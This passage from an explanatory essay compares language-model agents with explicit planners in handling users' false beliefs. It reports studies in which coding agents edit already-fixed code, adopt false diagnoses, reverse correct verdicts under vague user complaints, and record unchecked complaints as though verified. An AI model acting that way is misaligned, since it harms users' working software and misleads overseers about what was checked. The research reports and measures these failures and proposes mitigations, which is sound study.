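Such permission can lead coding agents to make needless changes. For *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave agents 200 real bug reports along with code in which somebody had already fixed the bug. The user already had working software, so the agents should have left the code alone. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, changed it anyway in 35% to 65% of cases.

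In many of these cases the agent had noticed that the bug was gone. The results for Sonnet 4.6 depended on what else the prompt contained:

| Prompt | Recognised that the bug was gone | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| "Reproduce the bug, then fix it" | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| "Reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing" | 81.0% | 80.5% |

(The prompts are paraphrases.) Asking the agent to reproduce the bug made it notice the mistaken instruction more often, but it changed the code just as often until the prompt made doing nothing an acceptable result. More reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

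The researchers then tested 150 cases in which an earlier fix had failed to remove the bug. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3% of them. When it was also told that it was allowed to leave the code unchanged, the rate rose to 93.6%. Similarly, a household robot that is allowed to report that there is no tea may do so after checking only one cupboard.

A user can also be right that there is a bug but wrong about its cause, a mistake closer to mixing up two cupboards. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) adds a plausible but false diagnosis to a bug report. Some agents accepted the diagnosis even though what they saw contradicted it, and one applied a wrong fix as a result. Others never repeated the diagnosis but still looked for the bug where it suggested.

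### Complaints about correct work

Speakers can also be mistaken when they complain about finished work. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), a simulated user tells an agent that its work is wrong without naming anything that fails. When five Gemini models reviewed code, this kind of complaint made them reverse 12.2% of their correct verdicts. It lowered their confidence about as much when the code was right as when it was wrong. In longer coding sessions, the models made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of the mistaken complaints.

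Before the agent reads the user's reply, Bui has it write down its main claims, with its confidence in each and the supporting evidence, such as a test that passed. If the user complains about a claim the agent was at least 50% sure of, the agent keeps the work and asks what failed if the complaint is vague, or checks before changing anything if it is specific. If the agent was less sure of the claim, it asks about a vague complaint and acts on a specific one.

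With this list, the models reversed only 0.02% of their correct verdicts on code. In a test with finished reports, they spoiled 12.0% of the good ones, compared with 54.7% without the list. When they wrote the list after reading the complaint, they still spoiled 45.3%, because by then they tended to agree with the user. Telling a model to stand firm worked, but it also made the model reject more valid corrections.

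The list covers the agent's beliefs, which the agent needs before it can tell that a user is mistaken. It doesn't cover why the user thinks the work is wrong. The agent can therefore ask which case failed, but the method doesn't help it guess that the user is looking at yesterday's version.

### What an explicit planner still offers

Language models can interpret a far wider range of sentences than the planners can. CLIPS compares a sentence with commands built from a fixed set of actions, and SIFToM needs a complete list of goals in advance. A language model can interpret "I'm gasping for a cuppa" even if no one anticipated the phrase.

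A planner is more useful than a language model for judging how likely a goal is. Its probabilities follow from stated assumptions, although they are only as good as those assumptions, as the example of the two cupboards showed. Language models are often far too confident. Bui measured this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, using the Brier error. This is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right (1 or 0). Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.438, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying "50%" every time. Its error fell to 0.344 when it listed its key claims and rechecked the weakest one.

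A planner's assumptions are also easier to see than a language model's. A reader can see from the equations of CLIPS that it has no variable for the speaker's beliefs, and can add one. With a language model, the same assumption might show up only when something goes wrong. FISER is in between, because people can read the task it predicts. At level 2 it picked the right object 82% of the time but completed only 74% of the tasks, so some failures must have come from the planning. Written records can also mislead. In long coding sessions, agents sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later list as though they had checked it.

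A planner has to search from every goal and belief it considers, and somebody has to describe each new kind of task to it. A language model needs no such description, but every call takes time and costs money. Bui's method adds one call per turn. In coding sessions, the extra text fell by 85% when the agent wrote the list only if it was less than 90% confident in its work.

*Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches for robots that tidy kitchens. A language model generates weighted guesses about what the user wants and where hidden objects are. The program drops guesses that conflict with the robot's observations, and a planner uses the rest to choose the next action. If the remaining guesses hold less than 30% of the original weight, the program has the language model generate more, a safeguard that CLIPS lacks.

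In simulated kitchens, Tru-POMDP completed more tasks and used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) than planners that relied on language models throughout. The instructions were vague but never false. To handle false instructions, the system could also use its language model to suggest what the speaker might wrongly believe, so the planner would not have to consider every possible arrangement of the cupboards.

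### Will stronger models make the planner unnecessary?

The best argument that they will is how quickly models have improved. The table shows the percentage of mistaken complaints that Bui's five models gave in to without the list. A dash means no result.

| Gemini model | Reversed a correct exam answer | Spoiled a good report | Reversed a correct verdict on code | Made needless edits while coding |
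|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70.2 | 93.3 | 28.4 | – |
| 3.5 Flash | 66.2 | 100.0 | 22.6 | 56.0 |
| 3.6 Flash | 35.0 | 53.3 | 13.2 | 75.0 |
| 3.8 Flash | 20.0 | 26.7 | 12.7 | 80.0 |
| 4.0 Argon | 7.5 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 57.9 |

The verdicts on code come from one of two benchmarks, and on the other, Argon did slightly worse than Flash-Lite. Argon spoiled one of the 15 good reports with the list and none without it, so added structure may stop helping once a model is good enough. The household test by Yin and colleagues also suggests this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred nearly all of people's beliefs correctly without a planner. A fixed list of goals may only hinder such a model.

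But the last column of the table shows no such progress. When the models could edit the code themselves, Argon made needless changes about as often as 3.5 Flash. Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 declined impossible instructions about as rarely as its two smaller versions, and less often when it reasoned for longer. These models often seem to have enough knowledge to avoid the mistake but still make it.

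These tests support planners less strongly than it may seem, because permission to do nothing, or a list written in advance, also helped, and developers could probably train models to behave this way by default. None of the studies compared a current model with a planner like CLIPS on requests from speakers with false beliefs. For now, a planner seems most worthwhile where there are few possible goals and mistakes can't be undone, as with a key that works only once.
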